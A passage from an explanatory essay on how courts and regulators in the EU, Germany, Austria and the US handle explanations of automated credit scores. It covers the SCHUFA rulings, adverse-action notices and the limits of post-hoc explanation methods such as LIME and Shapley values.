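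She asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the figure and received general information about the types of data it uses. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse thought that was enough. She sued the authority in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU Court of Justice in October 2021 whether Article 22 covers a credit score.

The Court of Justice answered in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* in December 2023. SCHUFA's software calculates scores without human involvement, so the dispute was about whether a score is a decision and whether it significantly affects the borrower. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make, continue or end a contract. In that case, the score largely determines a refusal before the bank issues it. Any other reading would have left borrowers unprotected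 against the problem Blasek describes.

Borrowers could now demand the logic of the score from SCHUFA itself. The ruling also put the lawfulness of scoring in doubt, because Article 22 allows automated decisions only if the person explicitly consents, if they are necessary for a contract between the person and the company, or if a law with suitable safeguards permits them. The Court of Justice left German judges to decide whether an existing German provision on scoring was such a law. They must also decide, case by case, whether a score played a determining role, as PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* explains. Most of the later lawsuits have depended on that question.

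### What the scorer has to explain

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned the content of the explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the judges call CK, a €10-a-month contract because a credit scorer rated her as a bad risk. Yet the scorer showed CK a very good score and told her that it gave certain facts about her social and demographic background "equal weighting". The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company had described one calculation and used another.

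That court appointed an expert, who said CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data count the same (a formula might treat everyone aged 30 to 35 alike). The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

The Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this requirement, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The company must give this explanation even if its model is complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data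 would have changed the result, a kind of counterfactual explanation. In CK's case, the company would also have to explain any difference between the score it had shown her and the assessment it had sold to the operator.

The judges are surely right that a formula is the wrong tool for most people, but the loan applicant in the earlier example needed the lender's exact weights to prove her case. A borrower with a statistician's help may want them too, and the judgment gives her no clear right to them. It also leaves the company some freedom to choose which change in her data to tell her about, which worried Huang and Grote.

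The court was stricter with companies on trade secrets. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that relies on a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Amsterdam judges had also refused to let Uber withhold everything, but the Luxembourg court added the requirement that someone other than the company examine the supposed secret, though the borrower may still see very little of it.

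CK's case then went back to the court in Vienna. There seems to be no public record of what the company finally told her, or of whether any phone operator reconsidered her application.

### The judgment on the score of 85.96%

In late 2025, the Wiesbaden court ruled that SCHUFA must tell the German woman which of her data it used, why those data help predict whether somebody will pay, and whether her neighbourhood played a part. (PPC Land dates the ruling to 19 November, and IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, to 19 December.) SCHUFA must also rank the factors by their influence on the score, explain how changes in them would alter it, and say why 85.96% counted as a high risk. It may keep secret the formula, the exact coefficients and the make-up of its comparison groups.

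TeamBank had argued that the score was only one of several considerations, along with income and existing debts. But it had confirmed that it requested a score for every EasyCredit application, and SCHUFA had built that scorecard specifically for EasyCredit, using the bank's own records of defaults. The court reasoned that a bank wouldn't order a custom-made score unless it meant to use it. The judges also saw little left to protect, since SCHUFA had announced in April 2025 that it would replace its old scores with one that anyone could calculate.

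Because the woman had sued the data protection authority, the court could not directly order SCHUFA to send her an explanation. It told the authority to take action against SCHUFA and let it choose the measures. The court also permitted an appeal. There seem to be no reports that anyone has appealed or that she has received an explanation. Any explanation would now come more than seven years after the refusal, and the judgment does not require TeamBank, which was not the defendant, to reconsider her application.

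### Recalculating a score without each item of data

The Landgericht (regional court) in Bayreuth had meanwhile worked out a more precise form of explanation in a civil case, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). A woman had applied to a series of banks for consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, and every one refused her. The judge asked her about each score on SCHUFA's list of those it had sent out. He was convinced that on 19 occasions between December 2022 and October 2023 a company had turned her down after receiving a score.

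For each of these occasions, SCHUFA had to tell her the score, the data behind it, and what the score would have been without each item. For example, the invented lender from the first section starts from 500 points, adds 120 for the applicant's three-year-old account, and subtracts 120 for a missed payment that never happened.

| What the lender leaves out | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 + 120 − 120 | 500 |
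| The missed payment | 500 + 120 | 620 |
| The age of the account | 500 − 120 | 380 |

The applicant learns, without needing the formula, that an event that never happened lowered her score by 120 points. The lender can't report a more convenient item instead of the damaging one, because it has to go through them all. The judge also anticipated that such a list could mislead. Suppose a lender subtracts 120 points no matter how many payments a person has missed, and the file shows two. If the lender leaves out only one of them, the score stays at 500, so both look harmless. The order therefore requires SCHUFA to group similar items that make no difference on their own and to give the score without the whole group.

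The table still doesn't show that the lender accepts applicants with 600 points or more. In the invented case one company sets both the score and the threshold, but in reality the bank sets the threshold, and SCHUFA may not know it. A borrower who gets the Bayreuth explanation learns which items lowered her score most, but not whether correcting one would have got her the loan.

SCHUFA again pleaded trade secrecy. The judge thought that a mathematical formula would be useful to competitors but not to a borrower, and that nobody could rebuild the system from the information he had ordered SCHUFA to disclose. He added that SCHUFA's market position probably depends less on its software than on the many companies that regularly send it data. SCHUFA told the court that it intended to give comparable information in future cases. If it has done so, that may have helped more people than the judgment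 did.

The woman also received €3,000 in damages, less than the minimum of €5,000 she had asked for, because she felt powerless not knowing which data counted against her or how to behave. The judge limited the award partly because she would probably have done no better if SCHUFA had followed the rules. Her own bank had also refused her, and SCHUFA had not sent that bank a score when it enquired. She had to bear three-quarters of the costs because most of her other claims failed. A court in Bremen awarded €1,000 to a man who had been unable to rent a home or get insurance because of his score, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*. Such awards will hardly affect the finances of a group that SCHUFA (2026) says had revenue of €304 million in 2025, which works out to about €3,000 every five minutes.

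The Bayreuth judge also found that SCHUFA had breached Article 22 in a way his order did not remedy. People could correct individual items of data, but SCHUFA had no procedure for them to contest the resulting score or have a human review it. The woman had asked the court to forbid purely automated scores altogether. The judge rejected this request as too general, because whether a score is lawful depends on how a particular customer uses it.

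### Claims that failed for lack of a decision

Other German courts dismissed very similar claims. In LG München II's *Rechtmäßigkeit automatisierter Bonitätsscoreerstellung* (2025), decided three weeks before the Bayreuth case, a man blamed his score for several setbacks. He said landlords had turned him down, but he couldn't remember whether he had shown them a score, and the SCHUFA certificate meant for landlords doesn't contain one. A bank had asked for a larger deposit on a car because of a specific bad entry in his file, not his score. A lender that refused to finance a virtual reality headset wrote that the refusal was an automated decision under Article 22, but nothing showed that the lender had received a score from SCHUFA.

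The Munich judges held that he had to prove that a score had been decisive in a particular case, and had not done so. They also accepted SCHUFA's claim of trade secrecy. Finally, they held that a company has fulfilled a request for information once it declares its answer complete, even if the person who asked suspects the answer is wrong.

In LG Nürnberg-Fürth's *Reine Scorewerterstellung und -weitergabe stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung dar* (2025), a man with an even weaker case complained that a bank would not let him have a proper current account. He was listed in the public register of debtors, and SCHUFA doesn't calculate scores for banks in such cases, so it had never sent the bank one. An explanation of a score could not have told him why the bank had refused.

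These dismissals do not prove that borrowers can rarely show that a score mattered. The claims in Bayreuth, Munich and Nuremberg were almost identical, including their wording and the demand for at least €5,000, so lawyers were presumably filing the same complaint for many clients without checking each client's story closely. The Bayreuth claimant won because she could match her refusals to entries on SCHUFA's list.

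But the courts also disagreed about who has to prove how a company used a score. The Bayreuth judge presumed that a company that pays for a score relies on it, especially in mass business such as small loans, where it would be very unusual for staff to review a bad score individually. SCHUFA could have rebutted this presumption by asking its customers what they did. The Munich court refused to presume reliance, because a lender may well consider the person's income, wealth and the details of the planned contract, which SCHUFA doesn't normally know.

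Both views have merit, but the Bayreuth approach seems fairer. A borrower can't see how a bank makes lending decisions, just as Uber's drivers couldn't see what its reviewers in Kraków did, whereas SCHUFA has a contract with the bank. A borrower who can't prove how the bank used the score might do better to ask the bank for the information. The man who wanted the headset had a letter in which the lender said it had made an automated decision.

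Appeal courts have mostly sided with SCHUFA. In June 2025, the regional appeal court (Oberlandesgericht, or OLG) in Nuremberg stated in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that an abstract danger that a score might influence somebody is not enough. The Munich OLG took the same position a month later in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025). Both were preliminary notices, which German appeal judges usually send when they intend to reject an appeal without a hearing. The man with the headset received one in October 2025.

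Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, has since settled the test but not the individual cases. It heard five parallel cases in June 2026 (dpa-AFX, *Bundesgerichtshof prüft Auskunftsanspruch gegen Schufa*, 2026). SCHUFA had already sent the claimants their stored data and the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months. According to Schebitz's *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (2026), its tables also showed each score's risk class and the types of data used, with the default risk attached to each. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA calculated the scores from the data.

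In October the Bundesgerichtshof partly set aside four judgments by the Dresden appeal court. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that a borrower can demand further details only if a company based its decision substantially on the score. Schebitz thinks the ruling brings clarity but also sets higher hurdles for consumers. According to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), the Dresden court must rehear the four cases, so these claimants can still try to show that a score harmed them.

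### Austria's requirement of a real refusal

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, takes the same approach. In April 2019 a mail-order company looked up a man's score at a credit agency. Two years later he asked the agency for his data and, when he got no answer, complained to the data protection authority. The authority ordered the agency to explain its logic. A lower court agreed, finding that the company's system could automatically refuse to let customers with bad scores pay by invoice or in instalments.

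The credit agency objected that it would then have to explain itself whenever it might have contributed to an automated decision "somehow, somewhere, at some time". On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set aside the lower court's judgment. The lower court had found that a bad score could lead to a refusal, but not that the company had refused this man anything. People have a right to learn the logic behind a score only if an actual decision was made about them and the score played a decisive part in it. The man still has no explanation, more than five years after his first request.

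The rule makes some sense, because the right exists to help people contest decisions, and someone who hasn't been refused has nothing to contest. But it means a person can't use this right to find out what is lowering her score before she applies for a mortgage. She has to apply, be refused, find out which agency the lender consulted, and then show that the score decided the outcome. A refused applicant in the United States gets the lender's main reasons without having to prove any of this, though in much less detail than the Bayreuth court ordered.

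### Whether a score can be wrong

A borrower who overcomes these obstacles and gets an explanation may want SCHUFA to correct the score. The GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. In LG Landshut's *Keine Berichtigung von Score-Werten* (2025), a man with a score of 20.22 out of 100 relied on this right. SCHUFA had recorded two debts that he had paid very late. One was a €1,311 phone bill, which he paid almost four years after his creditor had obtained an enforceable claim. He accepted that both entries were accurate but thought SCHUFA was storing them for too long.

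SCHUFA deleted the entries in January and April 2025, three years after the man had paid, as it normally does. He still asked for an order to correct his score so that it no longer reflected them, but the court refused. Following a 2014 Bundesgerichtshof ruling, it held that a score is a value judgment and therefore can't be "incorrect". It also rejected his claim for damages, partly because he wasn't sure whether he was employed when banks refused him loans for a car and a house. An appeal court issued a notice in the case in January 2026.

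The Bayreuth judge had rejected this view of scores a few months earlier. He wrote that computer programs don't have freedom of opinion, and that SCHUFA's scores are statements of fact because SCHUFA itself presents them as the result of a scientifically sound method.

For the man in Landshut the difference was mostly theoretical, because SCHUFA calculates a new score for every enquiry and his later scores would leave out the deleted entries anyway. It would matter to someone whose data are accurate but whose score is wrong because of a programming error, like the loan applicant who received no points for a three-year-old account. If a score can't count as incorrect, she can't have it corrected, even if a full explanation reveals the mistake. It seems better to treat the prediction and the arithmetic separately, since anyone with the formula can show that a company added up the points wrongly,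 even though nobody can show that one in seven is the wrong risk for a single person.

### A score that anyone can add up

In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced the score it had announced the year before. Its old system had six scores for different industries, based on more than 250 criteria, according to Blasek. The new score adds up points for twelve criteria, giving a total between 100 and 999. The criteria include the age of a person's oldest credit card, the time spent at the current address and the number of credit checks companies have made. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score and says that, for the first time, people see the same score as the companies that check them.

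Because the score is a sum, a person can work out the effect of a change without asking anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman has 620 points, including 60 for ten years at the same address, and that someone who has just moved gets 10. If she moved, her score would fall by 50 points to 570, and the drop would be the same however many points she had on the other eleven criteria. In Rotterdam's welfare model, which used 500 decision trees, the effect of one fact could depend on all the others.

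In principle this gives people more than any of the courts ordered, since they get both the formula and their data. They also don't have to prove that a bank relied on the score. The claimants in Munich and Vienna lost because they couldn't prove this.

However, the table of points explains a refusal only if the lender used this particular score. SCHUFA says the score applies to banks, telecommunications companies, shops and mail-order firms, but this describes its intended market and doesn't show how many companies have switched to it. The woman in Wiesbaden had a score from a scorecard made for a single loan product. A bank still using such a scorecard could refuse a customer with a good public score.

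### What consumers could do with the points

The best public evidence on how people have used the new score comes from vzbv, which examined cases from consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. It chose detailed accounts of especially striking problems and warns that they can't show how common the problems are. The cases also presumably leave out people whose score improved, since they had no reason to visit an advice centre.

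Many of the complaints came from people whose rating had dropped when the system changed, in one case from "outstanding" to "acceptable", although their finances had stayed the same. They wanted to know why, and several said that SCHUFA had replied with general remarks or not at all. They were asking about the difference between the old and new scores, but SCHUFA had published the full method only for the new one. In many cases the reason for the drop was probably that the rule had changed, and SCHUFA points out that the old and new values can't be compared directly.

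Even errors in the data, which should be the easiest problem to fix, can be hard to correct. One man found that SCHUFA had the wrong date for his move to his current address. SCHUFA offered to correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of residence and sent it in, and did not tell him where the date had come from. SCHUFA has good reason to ask for proof, since people would otherwise give themselves longer histories. It has a weaker reason to make the man pay for that proof, since the error may have come from somebody else.

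Some people could also change their behaviour, though not always in ways that make sense for them. Consumers told the advice centres that they had lost points for switching to a cheaper bank account, electricity supplier or phone contract. Others felt that they now had to plan such decisions around the score. Disclosure works here much as the Bayreuth judge hoped, by showing people which actions to avoid, but it may keep them with expensive providers. SCHUFA says it is working on a solution to the problem with changes of provider. For other criteria, such as the age of their oldest credit card, people can only wait.

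Many people understood the rule well enough and objected to it. A 22-year-old complained that SCHUFA treated the normal circumstances of his age as a risk. One consumer asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Another had more than €300,000 in available funds, no debts and a score of only 695. That score was not necessarily an error, because SCHUFA generally has no information on people's wealth. The score measures how much evidence SCHUFA has that a person handles credit reliably, and someone who has never needed credit leaves little evidence.

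SCHUFA says in its defence that its previous generation of scores dated from 2016, and that consumers have since taken out more small loans and made more use of comparison websites. It also stresses that no single criterion decides the result. These are fair points about the score as a whole, but they don't show that each criterion deserves its weight. Judging that would require figures on how often people with each characteristic fail to pay, which a table of points doesn't contain.

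Borrowers also have no obvious place to take such an objection. One man who asked SCHUFA to review a score he disagreed with said he was told that it was correct and could not change. In Bayreuth, the claimant had tried to stop SCHUFA from using address data. SCHUFA said, without being contradicted, that creditors often lose touch with people who move frequently or don't get paid by them, and the judge saw nothing unlawful in counting how often a person has moved. Consumers now know far more about the criteria than the claimant did, but they would get the same answer in court unless they could show that a criterion discriminates unlawfully or predicts nothing.

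Lawmakers have more room to change the criteria. A new provision of the German data protection act, § 37a, was due to take effect in November 2026. It governs which data scorers may use and how they must explain their scores. It is also meant to give scoring a clear legal basis, after the EU Court of Justice doubted the existing one, so borrowers may find it harder to argue that scoring itself is unlawful. The vzbv wants lawmakers to go further and let people ask for an exception when their circumstances don't fit the criteria. It also wants consumers to be able to find out how a score affects their chances of getting a particular loan or phone contract, which even a complete table of points doesn't tell them.

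## Can an affected person check that an explanation is true?

The Austrian credit scorer told CK she had a very good score, although it had sold the phone operator an assessment that led to a refusal. She could tell something was wrong because the explanation contradicted the result. If the company had sent her a mediocre score and believable reasons for it, she would probably have found nothing to object to. The organisation that makes the decision usually also writes the explanation, and it keeps the evidence that would show whether the explanation is true.

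### Fifty years of reasons for refusing credit

Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, US lenders have had to give reasons to applicants they refuse. Congress thought that lenders who had to explain themselves would be less likely to discriminate, and that applicants could use the reasons to improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake.

A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either send her the reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, an official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the lender must disclose the principal reasons, and they must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. The commentary doesn't set a fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help. A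 lender that used a credit score must also disclose the score and the main factors behind it. The regulation's sample notice, which CustomsMobile reproduces, states that the applicant has a right to see her file at the credit agency.

However, the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant then learns which entry to check, but not what the lender believed about her or how much the factor mattered.

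The same duties apply to machine-learning models. CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) states that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons. A footnote adds that lenders who rely on approximate explanations must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that a second CFPB circular warned lenders not to pick reasons from the official sample checklist when none fits.

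The agency withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with its guidance on how to investigate disputed credit reports. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) also announced cuts to the agency's enforcement. The law, the regulation and the commentary remain in force and make no exception for complex models. Consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court, as the consumer law centre NCLC (2025) explains. But lenders no longer have an explicit instruction to validate approximate explanations, and have less reason to expect a federal investigation. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reported that the agency had issued a new circular in May 2026. The description closely matches the 2022 circular, and there seems to be no other record of a new one, so this may be a mix-up of the two.

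Applicants have also lost one way to use the reasons lenders give them. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the regulation has not included the "effects test" since July 2026. Under that test, a neutral-looking factor could count as discrimination because of its effect on a protected group. An applicant might learn from her notice that the lender penalises short credit histories, which disadvantages recent immigrants, but she can no longer use that test to challenge the practice. In November 2026 the campaign group Better Markets accused another bank regulator, the OCC, of ignoring fair-lending risks in its AI guidance, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

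Although these notices have existed for a long time, there seem to be no published figures on how many applicants have found an error because of one, or got credit after disputing the error. Such figures would be hard to collect because someone who finds a mistake may correct it at the credit agency and then apply to a different lender, which has no way of knowing that the first lender's notice helped.

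### Several honest explanations of one refusal

A lender that uses a points score can find the reasons for a decision by subtracting the applicant's points for each factor from the average for a reference group, then reporting the factors with the largest gaps. The CFPB accepts as the reference group either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. It also accepts any other method that produces substantially similar results.

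The choice of reference can change the answer. The invented lender from the first section starts at 500 points, adds 40 for each year the applicant's oldest account has been open, up to five years, subtracts 120 for each missed payment, and accepts anyone with at least 600. Its file on the refused applicant shows that her oldest account has been open for three years and that she missed one payment, so she scores 500.

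| Reference applicant | Reference score | Gap due to account age | Gap due to missed payment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years, 1 missed payment | 540 | 40 | 0 | Account age |
| 3 years, none missed | 620 | 0 | 120 | Missed payment |
| 5 years, none missed | 700 | 80 | 120 | Missed payment |

All three calculations are correct. The lender could get the first by comparing her with the average applicant, if that applicant earned 160 points for account age and lost 120 for missed payments. It would then give the age of her account as the only reason. If the recorded missed payment never happened, the notice would mislead her even though the lender was honest. She would check her oldest account, find that three years was correct, and probably give up.

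In this example, requiring the lender to use an accepted applicant as the reference would be enough. Nobody with a missed payment can reach 600 points, so the missed payment is the main reason whichever accepted applicant the lender picks. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference close to the passing mark, because the notice is supposed to show people where they fell short of approval. They examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing these notices. The procedure allows such a reference, but the researchers illustrated it with someone well inside the accepted range, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

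Even among people who barely passed, the choice of whom to compare an applicant with can change the leading reason for a refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, trained a model on simulated credit files and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant first with 50 people drawn from everyone who had barely passed, then with the 50 in that group whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant. The switch changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less. When they kept the same comparison people but replaced the trained model with the true risks, known from the simulation's design, the leading reason changed for 7%.

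In the most extreme case, an applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available credit on cards and similar accounts. The broad reference group used just as much of its credit but had fewer late payments, so late payments were the main reason. Everyone in the similar group also had late payments, but they used only 27% of their credit on average, so credit use became the main reason. Both answers are true, but the first compares the applicant with a typical person who barely passed, and the second with people who passed despite paying late.

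Lenders must also decide how to divide an effect that two facts have only in combination. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 units of risk, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo procedure uses Shapley values, a method from game theory. It replaces the applicant's facts, one at a time, with those of the reference applicant, does this in every possible order, and averages the effect of each replacement. Replacing either of the two linked facts first removes all 4 units, and replacing the other then removes nothing, so each gets an average of 2. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore list late payments and recent enquiries.

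Yet correcting the credit use entry alone would lower her risk by 4 units, more than correcting either of the listed facts. If that entry was false, she would have no reason to check it, because it wasn't listed. The lender could instead measure how her risk changes when it changes each fact alone. But this would miss any penalty that either of two facts is enough to trigger, because the penalty remains when only one of them is changed. This is why the judge in Bayreuth made SCHUFA group similar items.

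### Explaining a model that nobody can read

If the applicant obtained a points formula, she could at least redo the comparisons herself. A model made of hundreds of decision trees has no list of points to read, so companies often use separate software to explain its decisions afterwards. One popular program, LIME, creates many slightly altered versions of the applicant's data and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple formula to the results, counting the versions closest to her real data most heavily, and presents the formula's weights as the explanation.

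The simple formula only approximates the model near one person, and it depends on settings such as how many altered versions the software creates and how similar they must be to count. Another popular program, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which also vary with the definition used. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews work that found critical flaws in the most common definition. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared such methods, found that none was best in all conditions, and warns of explanations that are "plausible-sounding but inaccurate".

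Researchers measure an explanation's accuracy in conflicting ways, so auditors can't establish that it is true just by measuring accuracy. One test keeps only the facts the explanation lists and checks whether the model gives the same result. Another removes those facts and checks whether the result changes. Suppose again that either of two facts triggers a penalty, and the explanation lists one of them. The explanation passes the first test, because that fact alone is enough for the penalty, but fails the second, because the other fact still triggers it. Shanklin and colleagues show that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that an auditor has to justify the choice of test by what the explanation is for.

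### The argument that explanations fail between opponents

Bordt, Finck and colleagues are much more pessimistic in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers looking for a fault in their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may sue. The engineers want the most informative explanation, but the bank has an incentive to choose one that the applicant can't contest, because she could use it as evidence.

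Because the explanations are ambiguous, the bank can choose among many of them by varying the method, the settings or the reference applicant. An outsider can't show that its choice was wrong because there is no single correct explanation to compare it with. Bordt and colleagues don't think testing solves the problem either. At best an examiner can check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and one with enough access to do more would learn more by testing the decisions directly. They conclude that lawmakers should pursue their goals by other means. If a society won't trust the company with any discretion, it should forbid models that nobody can read and require simpler ones.

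The table above shows that a company can mislead people without lying, even when its model is simple. The invented lender's formula fits on one line, but the lender could still pick the reference that hides the missed payment. A simple formula helps the applicant only if she sees it.

The argument also seems stronger for data errors than for discrimination. A bank that turns away a reliable customer because of a false entry loses business, so it has some interest in helping her find the mistake, but it has no such interest in revealing that its model penalises people for their ethnicity. A notice may therefore be a reasonable way to catch wrong data but a poor way to catch discrimination, even though Congress intended it for both.

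In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) offer the strongest technical reply. They accept that a bank may cheat and try to make cheating detectable.

1. Before it decides any cases, the bank publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights. The code reveals nothing about the weights, but the bank can't later swap in other weights without the mismatch showing.
2. When it refuses someone, the bank sends her the decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic certificate that a calculation is correct which keeps its secret inputs hidden.
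3. Her computer checks the proof. If it passes, the explanation came from the committed model and the bank followed the agreed method.

The bank and the applicant each contribute a random number to the choice of altered applicants, so the bank can't pick convenient ones. In tests with neural networks on standard datasets, creating a proof took at most 90 seconds on a server with 64 processors, and checking one took 0.12 seconds. At that speed, a lender with a million refusals a year would need about three such servers running constantly. That seems affordable for a large bank, though its real model may be bigger than those tested.

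This answers the worry that a bank might use one model to decide and another to explain. The ambiguity remains, because the bank could choose a flattering explanation method and settings before committing to them, so a regulator would have to prescribe both. Shanklin and colleagues show that the purpose of a notice can rule out some choices, such as a reference applicant far above the passing mark. But they leave open how to divide an effect that two facts produce only in combination.

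Freiesleben and colleagues raise a separate problem that would remain even if every explanation were honest. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances. That looks absurd, and she may rightly infer that the model misjudges somebody's risk. But it may be misjudging applicants slightly different from her, and the error may not change any decision, so her own refusal could still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues call this "somewhere inaccuracy" and think it gives her only weak grounds to have the decision overturned.

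### Experiments with lay people

It is unclear whether refused applicants would notice a false explanation. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) used six written scenarios to study how lay people judge explanations that contrast an AI decision with an alternative or pick out a few of its causes. In one scenario, a woman asks her bank's chatbot why it refused her a loan, and wonders whether her age or retirement counted against her. People in such a study could judge a false explanation favorably if it was clear and relevant.

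*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) recruited 48 people online to make parole decisions. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with AI advice and some with advice plus an explanation of its fairness. The explanations made their decisions fairer. But the researchers simulated the explanations with a random number generator, so the experiment shows how people react to a warning about bias, not whether they can tell a true explanation from a false one. The participants also acted as the parole board, not the prisoner, who has more at stake and knows facts about the case that the board doesn't.

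Researchers do not seem to have given people who were refused a mix of true and false explanations and recorded which ones they challenged. Without such an experiment, it is hard to know whether better notices would lead to more justified appeals, or whether a confident explanation would mostly persuade people to accept the result.

### Ways to check an explanation

The easiest check is to ask the lender to review its decision. The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, lets borrowers request a human review of a credit assessment even if automated processing was only part of it, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). This can correct a mistake, but the review is not independent because the lender carries it out.

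An independent person could rerun the decision using the recorded data and the model. For the invented lender, this would take a minute with a calculator. If the model was learned from data, the company has to keep the exact version that made the decision, because a retrained one may give a different result. Rerunning the decision would reveal a mismatch like the one in CK's case, but it wouldn't by itself show which fact mattered most.

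An applicant could check the lender's explanation by querying the model herself. This what-if access would show her the effect of the missed payment, whatever reason the lender had given. Testing a model with 50 inputs one fact at a time would take 50 queries, which is the cap Stewart proposes. Testing every pair would take another 1,225, and some effects appear only when two inputs change together. The cap is therefore generous for someone who suspects a particular entry but too low for someone searching for an unknown fault. Entering her real file first would show her whether the result matches the original decision. If it doesn't, the lender may have changed the model. The lender would have to pay for the service and accept some risk that users will reconstruct its model.

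Both checks depend on logs that the company records when it makes the decision. A useful log would contain the input data, the model version, the score, the threshold and the reference group used to choose the reasons. Storing this data should cost very little. A file with 315 facts, as in Rotterdam's welfare model, needs about 2.5 kilobytes if each fact takes eight bytes, so a million decisions would fit on a cheap memory stick. Keeping old models usable and protecting the personal data presumably cost more, but there seem to be no published figures. The company could rewrite its own log unless it gives a regulator a commitment like the one in ExpProof at the time of the decision.

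A court can appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did for CK. An expert with full access can run all these checks, as well as one that an applicant could hardly do alone. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest looking for equally good models that give different results for the same person. If one model accepts her and another that predicts just as well refuses her, the refusal depends on the lender's arbitrary choice between them. To look for such models, the expert needs the training data and time to build them. The court also has to find someone to pay for the work. Idaho's bill for the plaintiffs' lawyers was $400,234. It covered much more than technical analysis, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of investigating an algorithm, but even a small part of it would be too much to spend on a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. Experts may also disagree, as the two sides' experts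 in Idaho did about how to repair the budget tool.

Finally, a judge can examine the material in private, which suits companies with real secrets. EU law already has a court or regulator decide how much of a claimed trade secret the person may see. A judge could check a points formula this way, but would probably need an expert for anything like Rotterdam's 500 decision trees. The applicant also can't correct errors in material she hasn't seen. A judge who read the invented lender's file in private would find that a missed payment led to the refusal, and would have no reason to suspect that the applicant never missed one.

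The applicant needs to see the data because she is the one who knows that the missed payment is false. From January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). That data would include the false missed payment, whichever reference applicant the bank had used to choose its reasons.

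## Can people win without seeing the rules?

Claimants have won while all or part of an algorithm stayed hidden. In Idaho, Judge Winmill froze the care budgets because the state had explained its cuts badly, before anyone had shown that the formula was unreliable. Elsewhere, some claimants persuaded a court that the secrecy was itself unlawful. Others made the organisation prove that its system was fair, or used the system's results as evidence.

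### Secrecy as a breach in itself

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. It applied risk models to linked public databases and produced "risk alerts" (Asser Institute, 2020). Two individuals and five organisations, including a lawyers' human rights committee and a national council of benefit claimants, sued the state. They challenged the legislation behind SyRI, so they did not have to find someone the software had wrongly flagged.

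The Dutch government would not reveal the risk model or indicators behind SyRI, its welfare surveillance system, even to the judges. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) reports that in February 2020 the court found the legislation in breach of Article 8, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only in proportion to its aim. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but SyRI was too opaque for anyone to check whether it struck a fair balance between that aim and private life. Nazir's *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* reports that they also saw a substantial risk of discrimination by income or ethnicity, because the government used SyRI in so-called problem neighbourhoods.

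The state had to stop using SyRI. Reports of the ruling mention no compensation, and no reopened investigations for people SyRI had already flagged.

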